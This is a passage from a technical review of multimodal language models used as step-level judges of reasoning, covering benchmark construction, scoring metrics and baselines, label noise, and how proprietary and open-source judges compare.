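# Multimodal language models as step-level judges of reasoning: reliability, and how proprietary and open-source judges compare

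## Specifying the task: what a step-level judge is asked to do

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input. Given a question about a chart, a circuit diagram or a drawing of a triangle, most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is a series of steps, each usually a sentence or a short paragraph, in which the model reads the image, recalls a rule, calculates and concludes. A simple program can check the final answer against an answer key, but checking the steps requires understanding the problem. Because human readers are slow and expensive, researchers often give this work to another multimodal language model, called a step-level judge. The judge reads the image, the question and the solution, and gives a verdict on each step.

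A small invented problem shows why the steps need a grade of their own. A figure shows a triangle ABC with angle A marked 50° and angle B marked 60°, and the question asks for angle C. A model writes:

1. To find angle C, start from the two angles marked in the figure.
2. The figure gives angle A = 40° and angle B = 60°.
3. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so angle C = 180° − 40° − 60°.
4. Therefore angle C = 70°.

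The final answer, 70°, is correct, so this solution passes when graded against an answer key. But step 2 misreads angle A by ten degrees, and step 4 gets the subtraction wrong by the same amount, since 180 − 40 − 60 is 80, so the two mistakes cancel. The same model may well fail on the next triangle, and the final score gives no sign of this.

Many real solutions reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check text-only solutions written by twelve open-source models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems. The share was 18.8% on the harder MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of largely Olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 and the exact figures have aged, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the study. *Curing Miracle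 Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways this happens. Some are numerical coincidences, as in the triangle example. In others, the question makes the error irrelevant, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks only for |x|.

A model can also misread an image and still reach the right answer. *PaLMR* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reports three cups on a table where four are visible but still answers correctly, because the wording of the question made the answer easy to guess. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents the reverse, solutions that describe the image faithfully and then reach a wrong answer. The final answer is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the steps are correct.

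### The formal task

The input is an image I, a question q and a solution divided into steps s₁ to sₙ. For each step sᵢ, the judge returns a label cᵢ, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In some versions of the task, the judge returns more than a label. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires a triple (cᵢ, eᵢ, rᵢ), where eᵢ is the type of error and rᵢ is a brief explanation of it. Its seven error types are numerical calculation, symbolic calculation, visual interpretation, reasoning, knowledge, understanding of the question, and failure to give a solution. In the triangle problem, step 2 contains a visual interpretation error and step 4 a numerical one. Distinguishing them helps in improving the model that wrote the solution, because training it on arithmetic will not teach it to read diagrams.

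Other versions of the task change the judge's output. *Grounding the Score* (2026) replaces the label with a reward between −1 and 1 for each step, and distinguishes only two types of error, misread images and faulty deductions. In *MMErroR* (2026), the judge sees a chain of reasoning that contains exactly one error and must name the error's type, but not its location.

### Three kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general model that receives its grading instructions in the prompt and has no special training for grading. The prompt that Ai and colleagues use tells the model to act as a teacher. It supplies the problem, the correct final answer and a student's solution, and tells the model to solve the problem itself before grading. The model must then return a list that repeats the full text of each step, followed by a 1 or a 0 and, for wrong steps, an error type and a short explanation.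 Changing the task means editing a paragraph of instructions. The drawback is the compute used for each grading, because the model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the output is longer than the solution it grades, even without counting any reasoning that precedes it.

A scoring process reward model gives a number for each step and no text. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, established the pattern at OpenAI with a text-only model trained on human step labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) writes the score of step t as

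rₜ = p(Eₜ = 0 | q, s₁, …, sₜ),

the probability that the step contains no error (Eₜ = 0), given the question and everything up to that step. In the multimodal case the image joins the question. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, place a plus sign after each step and take the probability that their 8-billion-parameter model assigns to it as the score. The model needs a single pass over the finished solution to score all its steps, which makes this the cheapest kind of judge to run once somebody has paid for the training. But the user gets no reasons, and has to choose a threshold below which a score counts as "wrong".

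The meaning of a step's score also depends on the training labels. Many scoring models learn from Monte Carlo labels, which are made by continuing a solution from a given step many times and counting how many attempts reach the correct final answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that these models measure whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer rather than whether the step is correct.

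The remaining kind is a process reward model that is specially trained for grading, like a scoring model, but writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Ai and colleagues trained open-source models partly in this way; the model works out its own solution and then grades the student's steps against it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a judge to extract the claims that a response makes about the image, compare them one by one with the image, and return the false ones. Such judges need special training and must also generate their output token by token. But, as Pandit and colleagues note of verifiers that write text, the user can describe the grading criteria precisely and use more computation on a hard case.

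The words "proprietary" and "open-source" describe access to a judge and can apply to any of these kinds. A proprietary judge, such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 in the tests of 2025, is available only through its maker's service. The user pays for each call and cannot keep a fixed copy. Ai and colleagues name high cost and unstable reproducibility as the main objections to relying on such models. An open-source judge, such as the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 models, has weights (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download. "Open-weight" would be more exact, since the training data often stay private, but papers in this field generally say "open-source". A prompted judge can be either. Outside the large companies, trained judges are mostly open-source, because researchers normally need a model's weights to retrain it.

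According to Ai and colleagues, researchers began using proprietary models as graders when hardly anyone had examined how reliable they were. Among the multimodal benchmarks of 2024, MathVerse used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to pick out the key steps of a solution and score them. OlympicArena used the same model to score the correctness of every step, and MM-Math used a multimodal model to find errors and classify them. If a grader passed wrong steps, weak reasoning would have looked sound, and readers could not have detected this from the published scores. This lack of testing prompted the benchmarks of 2025, including ProJudgeBench and VisualProcessBench, which compare judges' verdicts with labels from human experts.

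### Choices to fix before grading

Two graders who agree on all the geometry can still label the triangle solution differently. The table gives the labels under three common rules.

| Step | First error only | All errors, inherited ones included | All errors, earlier steps taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the marked angles | no error | neutral | neutral |
| 2. A = 40°, B = 60° | first error | wrong | wrong |
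| 3. C = 180° − 40° − 60° | not graded | wrong | correct |
| 4. C = 70° | not graded | wrong | wrong |

**First error or all errors.** Stopping at the first error is the older practice. Lightman and colleagues chose it partly to keep labelling costs down, because without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake. Zheng and colleagues add that it is unclear whether steps after an error count as correct. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Their judges therefore return only the position of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalises this idea by labelling the solution up to each step instead of the step alone, so every portion that extends past an error also contains it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via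 Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes everything after the first wrong step from its data. Multimodal work such as *MAMath-Bench* (2026) still follows the first-error convention.

One reason to mark all errors is that recent models often notice a mistake and repair it, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a judge that stops at the mistake misses the repair. Another is that solutions often contain several errors of different types, spread over different steps, as Ai and colleagues found. A first-error judge would report the misread angle in the triangle problem and never reach the subtraction. The first error is enough to decide whether to accept a solution, but diagnosis requires all of them.

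Only judges that mark all errors need a rule for steps that follow validly from an earlier mistake, and conventions differ most on this rule. Pandit and colleagues count any step derived from a mistake as wrong, following mathematics competitions, where full marks require a sound proof from beginning to end. At the other extreme, *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) has its judges assume that all previous steps are correct. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, marks where a violation occurs and does not automatically extend the label to later steps.

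*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate rule for reasoning about sound recordings. A later step is wrong if it introduces a new error, uses an earlier error as a factual premise, or reinforces the mistaken line of reasoning. Otherwise, a locally valid step is correct. Step 3 of the triangle solution fails under this rule because it uses the 40°, but a valid later remark that did not depend on that angle would pass. For solutions that correct themselves, *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step as correct if it repairs the mistake or makes an error-free fresh start.

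Published labels do not always come with a stated rule. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the annotators marked the sum 54 + 32 = 86 correct, although both numbers came from an earlier wrong step. In another, they marked incorrect a comparison of two functions that repeated a root misread from a graph. Both labels make sense if the annotators used yet another rule and asked whether each step, taken alone, states something true. The choice of rule can greatly change the number of errors counted. If a ten-step solution misreads a number at the start, all ten steps may count as errors under the strict rule, but only one if earlier steps are taken as given.

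Labeling conventions also differ on whether a true but unjustified step counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this mismatch explains most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly. At three successive points in training, the model placed 158, 236 and then 379 flags before the reference error. If this explanation is right, the model was getting better at applying *LeanPRM*'s convention, which made it look worse on ProcessBench.

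**Neutral steps.** Step 1 of the triangle solution states a plan and makes almost no claims. Wang and colleagues call a step neutral if it involves no reasoning or adds no information. About a tenth of the steps in their test set are neutral, and they leave these out of the score. Lightman and colleagues used the same label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor suggestion that is technically valid, so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels steps "OK" if they are correct but redundant or of little help. Leaving empty steps out of a test is safer, because a judge then gets no credit for approving a sentence that could hardly be wrong. But ambiguous steps may hide a real fault, and dropping them makes the test easier.

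**Splitting the solution.** *MagiC* (2025) treats every sentence as a step. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting at line breaks can produce uneven steps, from fragments to whole arguments, because some models break lines constantly and others hardly ever. They asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new breaks without changing the text. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded solutions whose final answer had changed. Ai and colleagues used the same model and split the solutions it altered by hand.

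Shorter steps let a judge locate an error more precisely, but they can separate an inference from its grounds. The split also changes the error rate. Step 2 of the triangle solution contains one false reading and one true one, so cutting it in half adds a correct step without removing the wrong one. Error rates are therefore comparable only between solutions split in the same way, and judges being compared should receive the same numbered steps.

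**Showing the judge the reference answer.** People find grading easier with a reference. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated over competition problems until they received reference solutions. Ai and colleagues give the judge similar help by putting the correct final answer in its prompt. This suits an audit of solutions to problems with known answers, but it is impossible when the judge has to choose among solutions to a new problem. VisualPRM therefore scores steps using only the image, the question and the solution being judged. A good result with the answer in the prompt is weak evidence of how well the same judge would do without it.

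The reference answer can also mislead a judge. In the triangle problem it is 70°, which matches the faulty solution's answer and so reveals neither mistake. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) creates such test cases by inserting one error into a sound solution while keeping the final answer correct. A judge that compares only final answers cannot distinguish the sound solution from the altered one.

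## Testing a judge against labelled steps: data sets, scores and baselines

A user can measure how reliable a judge is by running it on solutions whose steps are already labelled and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. Five public data sets provide labelled steps for multimodal reasoning, and they differ mainly in where the errors come from. ProJudgeBench and VisualProcessBench contain solutions that models wrote while trying to solve the problems, and people labelled every step. PRMBench-V, MMErroR and MPBench contain errors deliberately inserted with a language model.

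### Where the labelled steps come from

Ai and colleagues built ProJudgeBench from school-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. It has 2,400 solutions with 50,118 steps in total, written by GPT-4o and nine open-source multimodal models. Human experts labelled every step and identified the type of each error. Solutions average 20.8 steps, and the longest has 470. Errors in reading images most often first appear at the third step, while faulty deductions become more common later. Researchers can therefore use the data set to test whether a judge copes with long solutions and how its results vary by subject and type of error.

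Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench with questions from five existing collections. Four are mathematical, and the fifth, MMMU, has college-level questions in many subjects. The benchmark contains 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps, about nine per solution. GPT-4o wrote 870 of the solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 865, QvQ-72B-Preview 825 and InternVL2.5-78B 306. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-78B are also tested as judges, so each grades some of its own solutions. Thirteen annotators with at least a university degree saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the steps, and labelled each step correct, wrong or neutral. They could skip questions they did not understand, which probably removed some of the hardest questions.

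Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*, made PRMBench-V in three stages. First, GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each question. Next, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each tried to finish the solution with its last step removed, and the researchers kept the solution only if all three models reached the correct answer. Finally, GPT-4o rewrote each remaining solution nine times, each time introducing a different type of error and adjusting the later steps to follow from it. Nine rewrites for each of 907 questions give 8,163 cases. Human annotators used a checklist to assess, among other things, whether the original solution was sound and whether the error matched its intended type.

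Every question in PRMBench-V appears with all nine error types, so a judge's weakness on one type cannot come from harder questions. Only one of the nine is a misread image. The others include circular reasoning, contradictions between steps, overconfident claims, missing prerequisites and redundancy. A redundant step can be true, so a judge that looks only for false statements will accept it and be marked wrong.

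*MMErroR* used much more human checking. GPT-5 received an image, a question and the correct answer, and wrote a chain of reasoning with exactly one error, which had to lead to a wrong answer. Twenty experts, six professors and 14 doctoral students, then checked 10,000 such chains over 23 days, in three rounds with a different expert each time. They discarded a chain if its error was incoherent, was of the wrong type or fitted more than one type. The first round left 3,929 chains, the second 3,239 and the third 3,148, and a further rating for clarity and coherence cut these to 1,997. The experts rejected six in ten chains in the first round alone, which casts doubt on data sets where nobody checks a model's inserted errors one by one.

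*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) relied more on automatic filters. The researchers started from M³CoT, a collection of illustrated science, commonsense and mathematics questions with worked solutions, and used GPT-4o to introduce plausible errors. GPT-4 removed unreasonable cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the steps so that the researchers could remove cases where the error was too obvious. Of the 9,745 cases in the data set, 3,703 test the grading of steps, and only 322 of these are mathematical. The remaining 6,042 test whether a judge can choose among finished solutions or among possible next steps. Three annotators (a co-author and two undergraduates) checked 100 of the step-grading cases, fewer than 3%.

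| Data set | Size | Origin of the errors | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProJudgeBench | 2,400 solutions, 50,118 steps | mistakes of the models that wrote the solutions | experts labelled every step |
| VisualProcessBench | 2,866 solutions, 26,950 steps | mistakes of the models that wrote the solutions | annotators labelled every step |
| PRMBench-V | 8,163 solutions | GPT-4o inserted nine types | annotators used a checklist |
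| *MMErroR* | 1,997 solutions | GPT-5 inserted one error in each | three experts read each solution |
| MPBench (step grading) | 3,703 cases | GPT-4o inserted them | annotators checked a sample of 100 |

### Natural and inserted errors

Natural errors are the kind a judge will encounter in use. They occur in realistic proportions, with several in one solution, often one causing the next, and the data also include correct solutions. However, people have to find the errors, and the accuracy of each step's label depends on the annotator's attention. The errors also become less representative as models improve. The models behind ProJudgeBench and VisualProcessBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and a judge that catches their mistakes may do worse on the rarer and subtler mistakes of a current model.

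Whoever inserts an error knows where it is and can produce as many of each type as the test needs. However, the errors a language model inserts may differ from those that models make when they reason. *MMErroR* acknowledges that its chains may reflect errors and a style specific to GPT-5, and that real failures often involve several errors at once. Sometimes the wording also reveals that an error was inserted. A worked example in one of MPBench's prompts contains a flawed solution with the phrases "equating algebraic blunders" and "the incorrect conclusion is". A judge could object to such a solution because of these phrases alone, without looking at the image or doing any algebra.

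Seven models served as judges on both VisualProcessBench and MPBench in 2025. On both, they had to find all errors and were scored by macro F1 (explained below). Six did better on MPBench, where the errors were inserted. GPT-4o scored 60.3 on VisualProcessBench and 74.4 on MPBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3 and 74.9, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 60.5 and 65.2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B scored between 2.5 and 8.9 points higher on MPBench. InternVL2.5-38B was the exception, but its low score on MPBench may have another cause, discussed below. These results are only weak evidence that inserted errors are easier to catch, because MPBench also gives the judge the correct answer and contains little mathematics, the subject in which Xu and colleagues found judges generally weakest.

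Data sets of natural errors deserve more weight when choosing a judge. Inserted errors are better for finding which types of error a judge misses, because the natural sets may contain too few examples of a rare type to tell.

### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a test contains E error steps and C correct steps, and the judge flags h of the error steps (hits) and a of the correct ones (false alarms). The usual measures are then:

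- step accuracy, the share of all steps with the right verdict: (h + C − a) / (E + C)
- recall on error steps: h / E
- false alarm rate: a / C
- precision, the share of flags that are right: h / (h + a)
- F1 for error steps, the harmonic mean of their precision and recall: 2h / (h + a + E)
- F1 for correct steps, the same measure with approvals in place of flags: 2(C − a) / (2C + E − a − h)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, usually multiplied by 100. Wang and colleagues use it for VisualProcessBench, and Xu and colleagues call it "RM-Score". Chan and colleagues add strict accuracy, which gives the judge one point for a solution if it flags every incorrect step and no correct ones, and zero otherwise.

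The triangle problem from the previous section shows how these measures can differ. If earlier steps are taken as given, step 1 is neutral, step 3 is correct, and steps 2 and 4 are wrong. A judge that notices the misread angle in step 2 but misses the bad subtraction in step 4 finds half the errors and raises no false alarms. It is right about two of the three non-neutral steps, so its step accuracy is 67%. Both F1 scores are also 67, but its strict accuracy is zero.

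### Baselines on VisualProcessBench

A judge's score means little unless we know what a judge could score without reading the solution. Excluding neutral steps, VisualProcessBench has 16,585 correct steps and 7,691 incorrect ones, so 31.7% are incorrect. The table applies the formulas above to four hypothetical judges that don't read the steps and to one real judge.

| Judge | Recall on error steps | False alarm rate | Step accuracy | Macro F1 |
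|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every step correct | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 40.6 |
| Marks every step wrong | 100% | 100% | 31.7% | 24.1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 48.3 |
| Flags 31.7% of steps at random | 31.7% | 31.7% | 56.7% | 50.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (tested 2025) | 13.5% | 12.7% | 64.0% | 48.0 |

The imaginary judge that approves every step has the highest step accuracy, but its macro F1 is well below that of the judge that flips a coin, because its F1 for error steps is zero. This is why researchers use macro F1 when one class is much larger than the other.

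Wang and colleagues report a random-guessing score of 50.0 for every source of questions. A coin flip would give 50.0 only if half the steps were wrong, and here it gives about 48. The reported figure fits a guesser that knows the error rate and flags exactly that share of steps, which is the best score that random flagging can achieve. If a judge flags a share f of the steps at random and a share p of them is wrong, the two F1 scores are 2pf / (p + f) and 2(1 − p)(1 − f) / (2 − p − f), and their average peaks at one half when f = p. A macro F1 clearly above 50 is therefore evidence that the judge is using information from the solution, while a judge that ignores the solution can still score anywhere between 41 and 50.

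The last row of the table needs a derivation, since the paper gives only the two F1 scores of InternVL2.5-8B, 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for error steps. Putting the known counts into the formulas gives two equations with two unknowns:

2h / (h + a + 7,691) = 0.192

2(16,585 − a) / (40,861 − a − h) = 0.768

The solution is h ≈ 1,040 and a ≈ 2,100. The judge flagged about 3,140 of 24,276 steps. It caught 1,040 of the 7,691 error steps, a recall of 13.5%, and wrongly flagged 2,100 of the 16,585 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 12.7%. (The calculation treats all steps as one pool. If the two F1 scores are averages over the five sources, the counts shift a little.)

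These rates are almost equal, so the judge was hardly more likely to flag a wrong step than a correct one. When it flagged a step, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 31.7% for picking steps at random. Random guessing that flagged as many steps as InternVL2.5-8B did would have a macro F1 of 47.5, half a point below the model's score. Wang and colleagues rightly describe the model as reluctant to call a step wrong, but the few flags it raised also gave almost no information about which steps were wrong. A user who saw only its step accuracy of 64% might have thought it a mediocre judge and missed that it was useless for finding errors.

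Macro F1 can also be the same for judges that differ in how many errors they catch and how many false alarms they raise. VisualPRM-8B, the process reward model that Wang and colleagues trained, scored 62.0. A judge would get this score if it caught 40% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 17%, or 60% with a rate of 33%. The first judge suits a user who wants to act on each flag without checking it, and the second suits a user who will have people review the flagged steps. Readers can choose between such judges when a paper reports recall on error steps and the false alarm rate. They can also calculate these two rates, as above, when both F1 scores and the step counts are available.

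A lead of a few tenths of a point is not enough to show that one judge is more accurate than another. If the 24,276 steps were independent, a step accuracy near 64% would have a standard error of 0.3 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because steps in the same solution share an image, a question and often a mistake.

### Baselines on ProJudgeBench, and unreadable output

Ai and colleagues report step accuracy, so the always-correct baseline matters even more for their results. That baseline depends on the share of error steps, and the paper's two figures for this share do not obviously agree. It gives an average of 6.6 error steps in solutions of 20.8 steps, or 31.7%, but an overall error share of 21.6%. A judge that approves every step would score 68% on the first figure and 78% on the second.

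Both figures can be right if 6.6 is the average over flawed solutions only. An error share of 21.6% means about 10,800 error steps. At 6.6 per flawed solution, these would be spread over about 1,640 of the 2,400 solutions, leaving 760 without errors. This reading seems the likelier one, and it means that a program that labels every step "correct" would be 78% accurate. Several of the published accuracies are no higher than that, although judges with such scores may still find errors that the program never would.

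The baseline also varies by subject. In school biology, 15.7% of the steps are wrong, compared with 24.4% in competition chemistry. A judge that never flags an error would score 84% in biology and 76% in chemistry, and would appear to be better at judging biology.

Missing or unreadable output is a more plausible cause of accuracies far below 50% than wrong verdicts are. A coin flip scores 50% whatever the share of wrong steps, so a judge that gives a verdict on every step can score far below that only by marking most steps wrong. Marking every step wrong would score between 22% and 32%. Weak judges more often accept too many steps, as InternVL2.5-8B did. The judge has to repeat the full text of every step, and some solutions run to hundreds of steps. A model may stop early, merge two steps or break the format, which leaves the scoring program with nothing to compare with the label. If the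 program counts missing or unreadable verdicts as wrong, a judge that is right on 75% of the steps but produces readable verdicts for only 40% of them scores 30%.

Ai and colleagues do not state how they count unreadable output, although they met the problem in their training data, where they discarded samples in which the number of verdicts differed from the number of steps. Anyone who wants to use a very low published accuracy should check the evaluation code for the rule. A new test should report the share of readable output separately, because better instructions or a little training may fix a formatting fault, while poor judgement requires a better model.

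Macro F1 scores can also look suspect. On MPBench, InternVL2.5-38B scored 28.2 at finding all errors, against 50.0 for random guessing and 56.9 for the smaller InternVL2.5-8B. Yet it scored 55.3 at finding the first error, the highest of any model in the test. A judge that finds first errors so well is unlikely to be that bad at recognising errors in general.

### Strict accuracy and tests without sound solutions

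Strict accuracy is lower for long solutions. If a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in 70% of seven-step solutions but only 36% of twenty-step solutions. Strict accuracy scores from data sets with different solution lengths are therefore not comparable.

Strict accuracy scores can also mislead. The best result on PRMBench-V, 34% for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the 2026 paper, looks low, but a judge could score that on seven-step solutions while giving the right verdict on 86% of steps. However, if one of the seven steps is wrong, a judge that approves everything also has a step accuracy of 86%, and its strict accuracy is zero. Strict accuracy therefore removes the advantage of approving everything, but it gives a judge that finds two of three errors no more credit than one that finds none. For this reason, Chan and colleagues also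 compute precision and recall for each solution and average them. Many judges reach about 60% on both, with a strict accuracy of around 20%.

The researchers' procedure favours process reward models that score steps, because it takes the number of error steps from the answer key and flags that many of the lowest-scoring steps. Unlike prompted judges, these models never have to determine how many errors a solution contains, or whether it contains any. They also cannot flag too many steps or too few, so their false alarms always equal their misses. In actual use nobody knows the number of errors in advance, so the reward models would probably perform worse.

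All 8,163 cases in PRMBench-V contain an error, so it counts false alarms only on correct steps inside flawed solutions. It does not measure how often a judge wrongly flags an error in a fully correct solution. GPT-4o made the flawed solutions from verified ones, and the verified ones would be a natural control group.

The gap is wider with *MMErroR*, which contains no sound reasoning chains and asks for no verdicts on individual steps. In one version of the test, the judge is told that there is an error and must name its type. In the other, it may also answer "no error", which is never right. A judge that found fault with every solution would lose no marks for it, and the paper warns that the test does not measure false alarms. The test does measure missed errors. In the 2026 results, adding the "no error" option lowered LLaMA-4-Maverick's score from 39.5% to 18.1%, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's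 only from 66.7% to 61.4%. A large drop suggests that a judge approves flawed reasoning when it is not told to expect an error.

The published baseline for naming the error type is 23.5%, the score expected from choosing at random among the options. A better baseline is 44.1%, the score from always choosing the most common type, misapplied knowledge. That type accounts for 880 of the 1,997 errors, compared with 636 for misread images, 247 for misunderstood questions and 234 for faulty reasoning. Three of the twelve models tested, LLaMA-4-Scout, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, scored below 44.1% even when told that an error was present. They may still have understood some of the errors, but their overall scores are not enough to establish this.

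### How the treatment of neutral steps changes a score

The same judge can get different scores on the same data set. Wang and colleagues, who made VisualPRM-8B, report a score of 62.0 for it on VisualProcessBench. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested it in *TIM-PRM* and got 55.9. One known difference between the two tests is how they treat the 2,674 neutral steps. Wang and colleagues leave them out, while Kuang and colleagues count them as correct, so any neutral step the judge flags as an error counts as a false alarm.

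VisualPRM-8B sometimes gives a low score to an opening step that does little more than restate the problem. Kuang and colleagues inspected a sample of its mistakes, classified 57 of them, and found this error in 19. They suspect the training labels are the cause, because a hard problem yields few successful continuations from any starting point, so even a harmless first step gets a low score.

Counting neutral steps as correct could explain VisualPRM-8B's whole six-point drop only if the model flagged nearly all of them as wrong. A judge with a macro F1 of 62.0 that catches half the errors would have a false alarm rate of about 26%. Counting neutral steps as correct would lower its score to 59.6 if it flagged half of them and to 55.6 if it flagged them all. The result is much the same for a judge that catches 40% or 60% of the errors. The baselines change little, from 40.6 to 41.7 for a judge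 that approves every step and from 48.3 to 47.6 for a coin flip. Some of the drop probably has another cause, and a different threshold for calling a step wrong is an obvious candidate.

The results table in *TIM-PRM* combines the two conventions. The scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and most of the open-source models come from the earlier paper, which excludes neutral steps, while those for VisualPRM-8B and the new model come from the second procedure, which counts neutral steps as correct. Kuang and colleagues mark the borrowed figures, but a reader who ranks the whole column is comparing judges scored in slightly different ways. The new 8-billion-parameter model leads Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 61.7 to 60.5, a smaller gap than the change in VisualPRM-8B's score when it was retested. The new model's 5.8-point lead over VisualPRM-8B is better evidence because both were scored under the same procedure.

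### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Automatic labels would cost less than human ones, but they are too lenient for testing a judge. The training data for VisualPRM-8B carry Monte Carlo labels, which mark a step correct if at least one of sixteen continuations reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the wrong step has an 81% chance of being labelled correct. With four answer options and pure guessing, the chance is 99%. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* that steps with only a few successful continuations behave in training like mislabelled steps. In the version of the data they studied, 3.6% of the steps are labelled as errors, compared with nearly a third of the graded steps in VisualProcessBench. Leniency is only part of the reason for this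 gap, because the questions and the solvers also differ.

Human labels can also be wrong. The thirteen annotators of VisualProcessBench worked for three days at about 37 dollars a day each. They averaged about 690 steps each per day, or around 40 seconds a step in an eight-hour day, including the time to understand the problem. Wang and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, checked about a tenth of each and sent back any part in which they found mistakes. They do not report how often annotators agreed with each other. Some errors remain, and Kuang and colleagues had to set aside steps with a wrong label or reference answer when they inspected the failures of VisualPRM-8B.

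Ai and colleagues had annotators label a random part of ProJudgeBench a second time, relabelled solutions where the two sets of labels differed strongly, and discussed difficult cases in regular meetings. For MPBench, Xu and colleagues report agreement above 95% among the three people who checked the sample. They also warn that some errors may be labelled at the wrong position, especially in the harder mathematics problems.

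*MMErroR* reports two agreement figures. The first, 97.2%, is the share of chains that passed the third round of checking. Two earlier rounds had already removed the doubtful chains, so the rest were easier to agree on. The second is a Cohen's kappa of 0.796 on 300 chains. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If the experts were choosing among the four error types, in about the proportions of the final set, they would agree by chance on 32% of the chains, and a kappa of 0.796 would correspond to actual agreement on about 86%. The better group of human experts scored 89.5% on the finished test, so a judge that scored near 90% would have little room for measurable improvement on it.

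Label noise of this size explains little of the gap between the judges of 2025 and a perfect score. If 5% of the labels in VisualProcessBench were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still have a macro F1 of about 94, far above the low sixties that the best judges in the original comparison reached. Strict accuracy is more sensitive to noise, because one wrong label makes the whole solution count as misjudged. With nine or ten steps per solution, the same noise would limit a perfect judge to about 62%.

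Label errors matter more as judges improve. If a judge and the labels are each right on 95% of steps, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of steps, and the judge is right in half of those cases. Before rejecting a strong judge for its false alarms, it is worth having someone who has not seen the original labels recheck a sample of the disputed steps.

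## Choosing between proprietary and open-source judges

Ai and colleagues tested ten untrained models on ProJudgeBench in early 2025 and reported a "significant performance gap" between open-source and proprietary judges. The three proprietary models averaged 77% step accuracy and the seven open-source models 45%. Four of the open-source models, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, lowered that average by scoring between 11% and 35%, so low that unreadable output is a likely cause. The best models of each kind were much closer, at 85.1% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for InternVL2.5-38B, and this comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a single judge.

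The table shows the same comparison on six tests, ordered roughly by the models' age. It leaves out open-source models trained specifically for grading. In two of the tests, the judge compares two solutions instead of labelling steps. These are M-JudgeBench, from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, and the test in *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

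| Test | Score | Best proprietary judge | Best open-source judge | Proprietary lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProJudgeBench, early 2025 | step accuracy, % | GPT-4o, 85.1 | InternVL2.5-38B, 78.9 | 6 |
| VisualProcessBench, early 2025 | macro F1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 62.3 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 60.5 | 2 |
| PRMBench-V, published July 2026 | strict accuracy, % | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 34 | InternVL3-78B, 28 | 6 |
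| Multi-Crit, 2025 | agreement with people on which solution is better, % | o4-mini, 80.9 | InternVL3.5-38B, 69.8 | 11 |
| M-JudgeBench (process errors), 2026 | choosing the sound solution of two, % | Seed1.6-VL, 98.1 | GLM-4.5V with thinking, 98.8 | −1 |
| VisualProcessBench, retest of 2026 | macro F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B, 58.5 | 9 |
| *MMErroR*, 2026 | naming the error type, % | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 66.7 | Kimi-K2.5, 60.2 | 6 |
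| the same, with a "no error" option | as above | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 61.4 | Kimi-K2.5, 51.6 | 10 |

The best proprietary judge usually scores at least six points higher than the best open-source judge. But often only one or two proprietary models have this lead, and other proprietary judges do no better than the best open-source ones.

### Tests of models from 2024 and 2025

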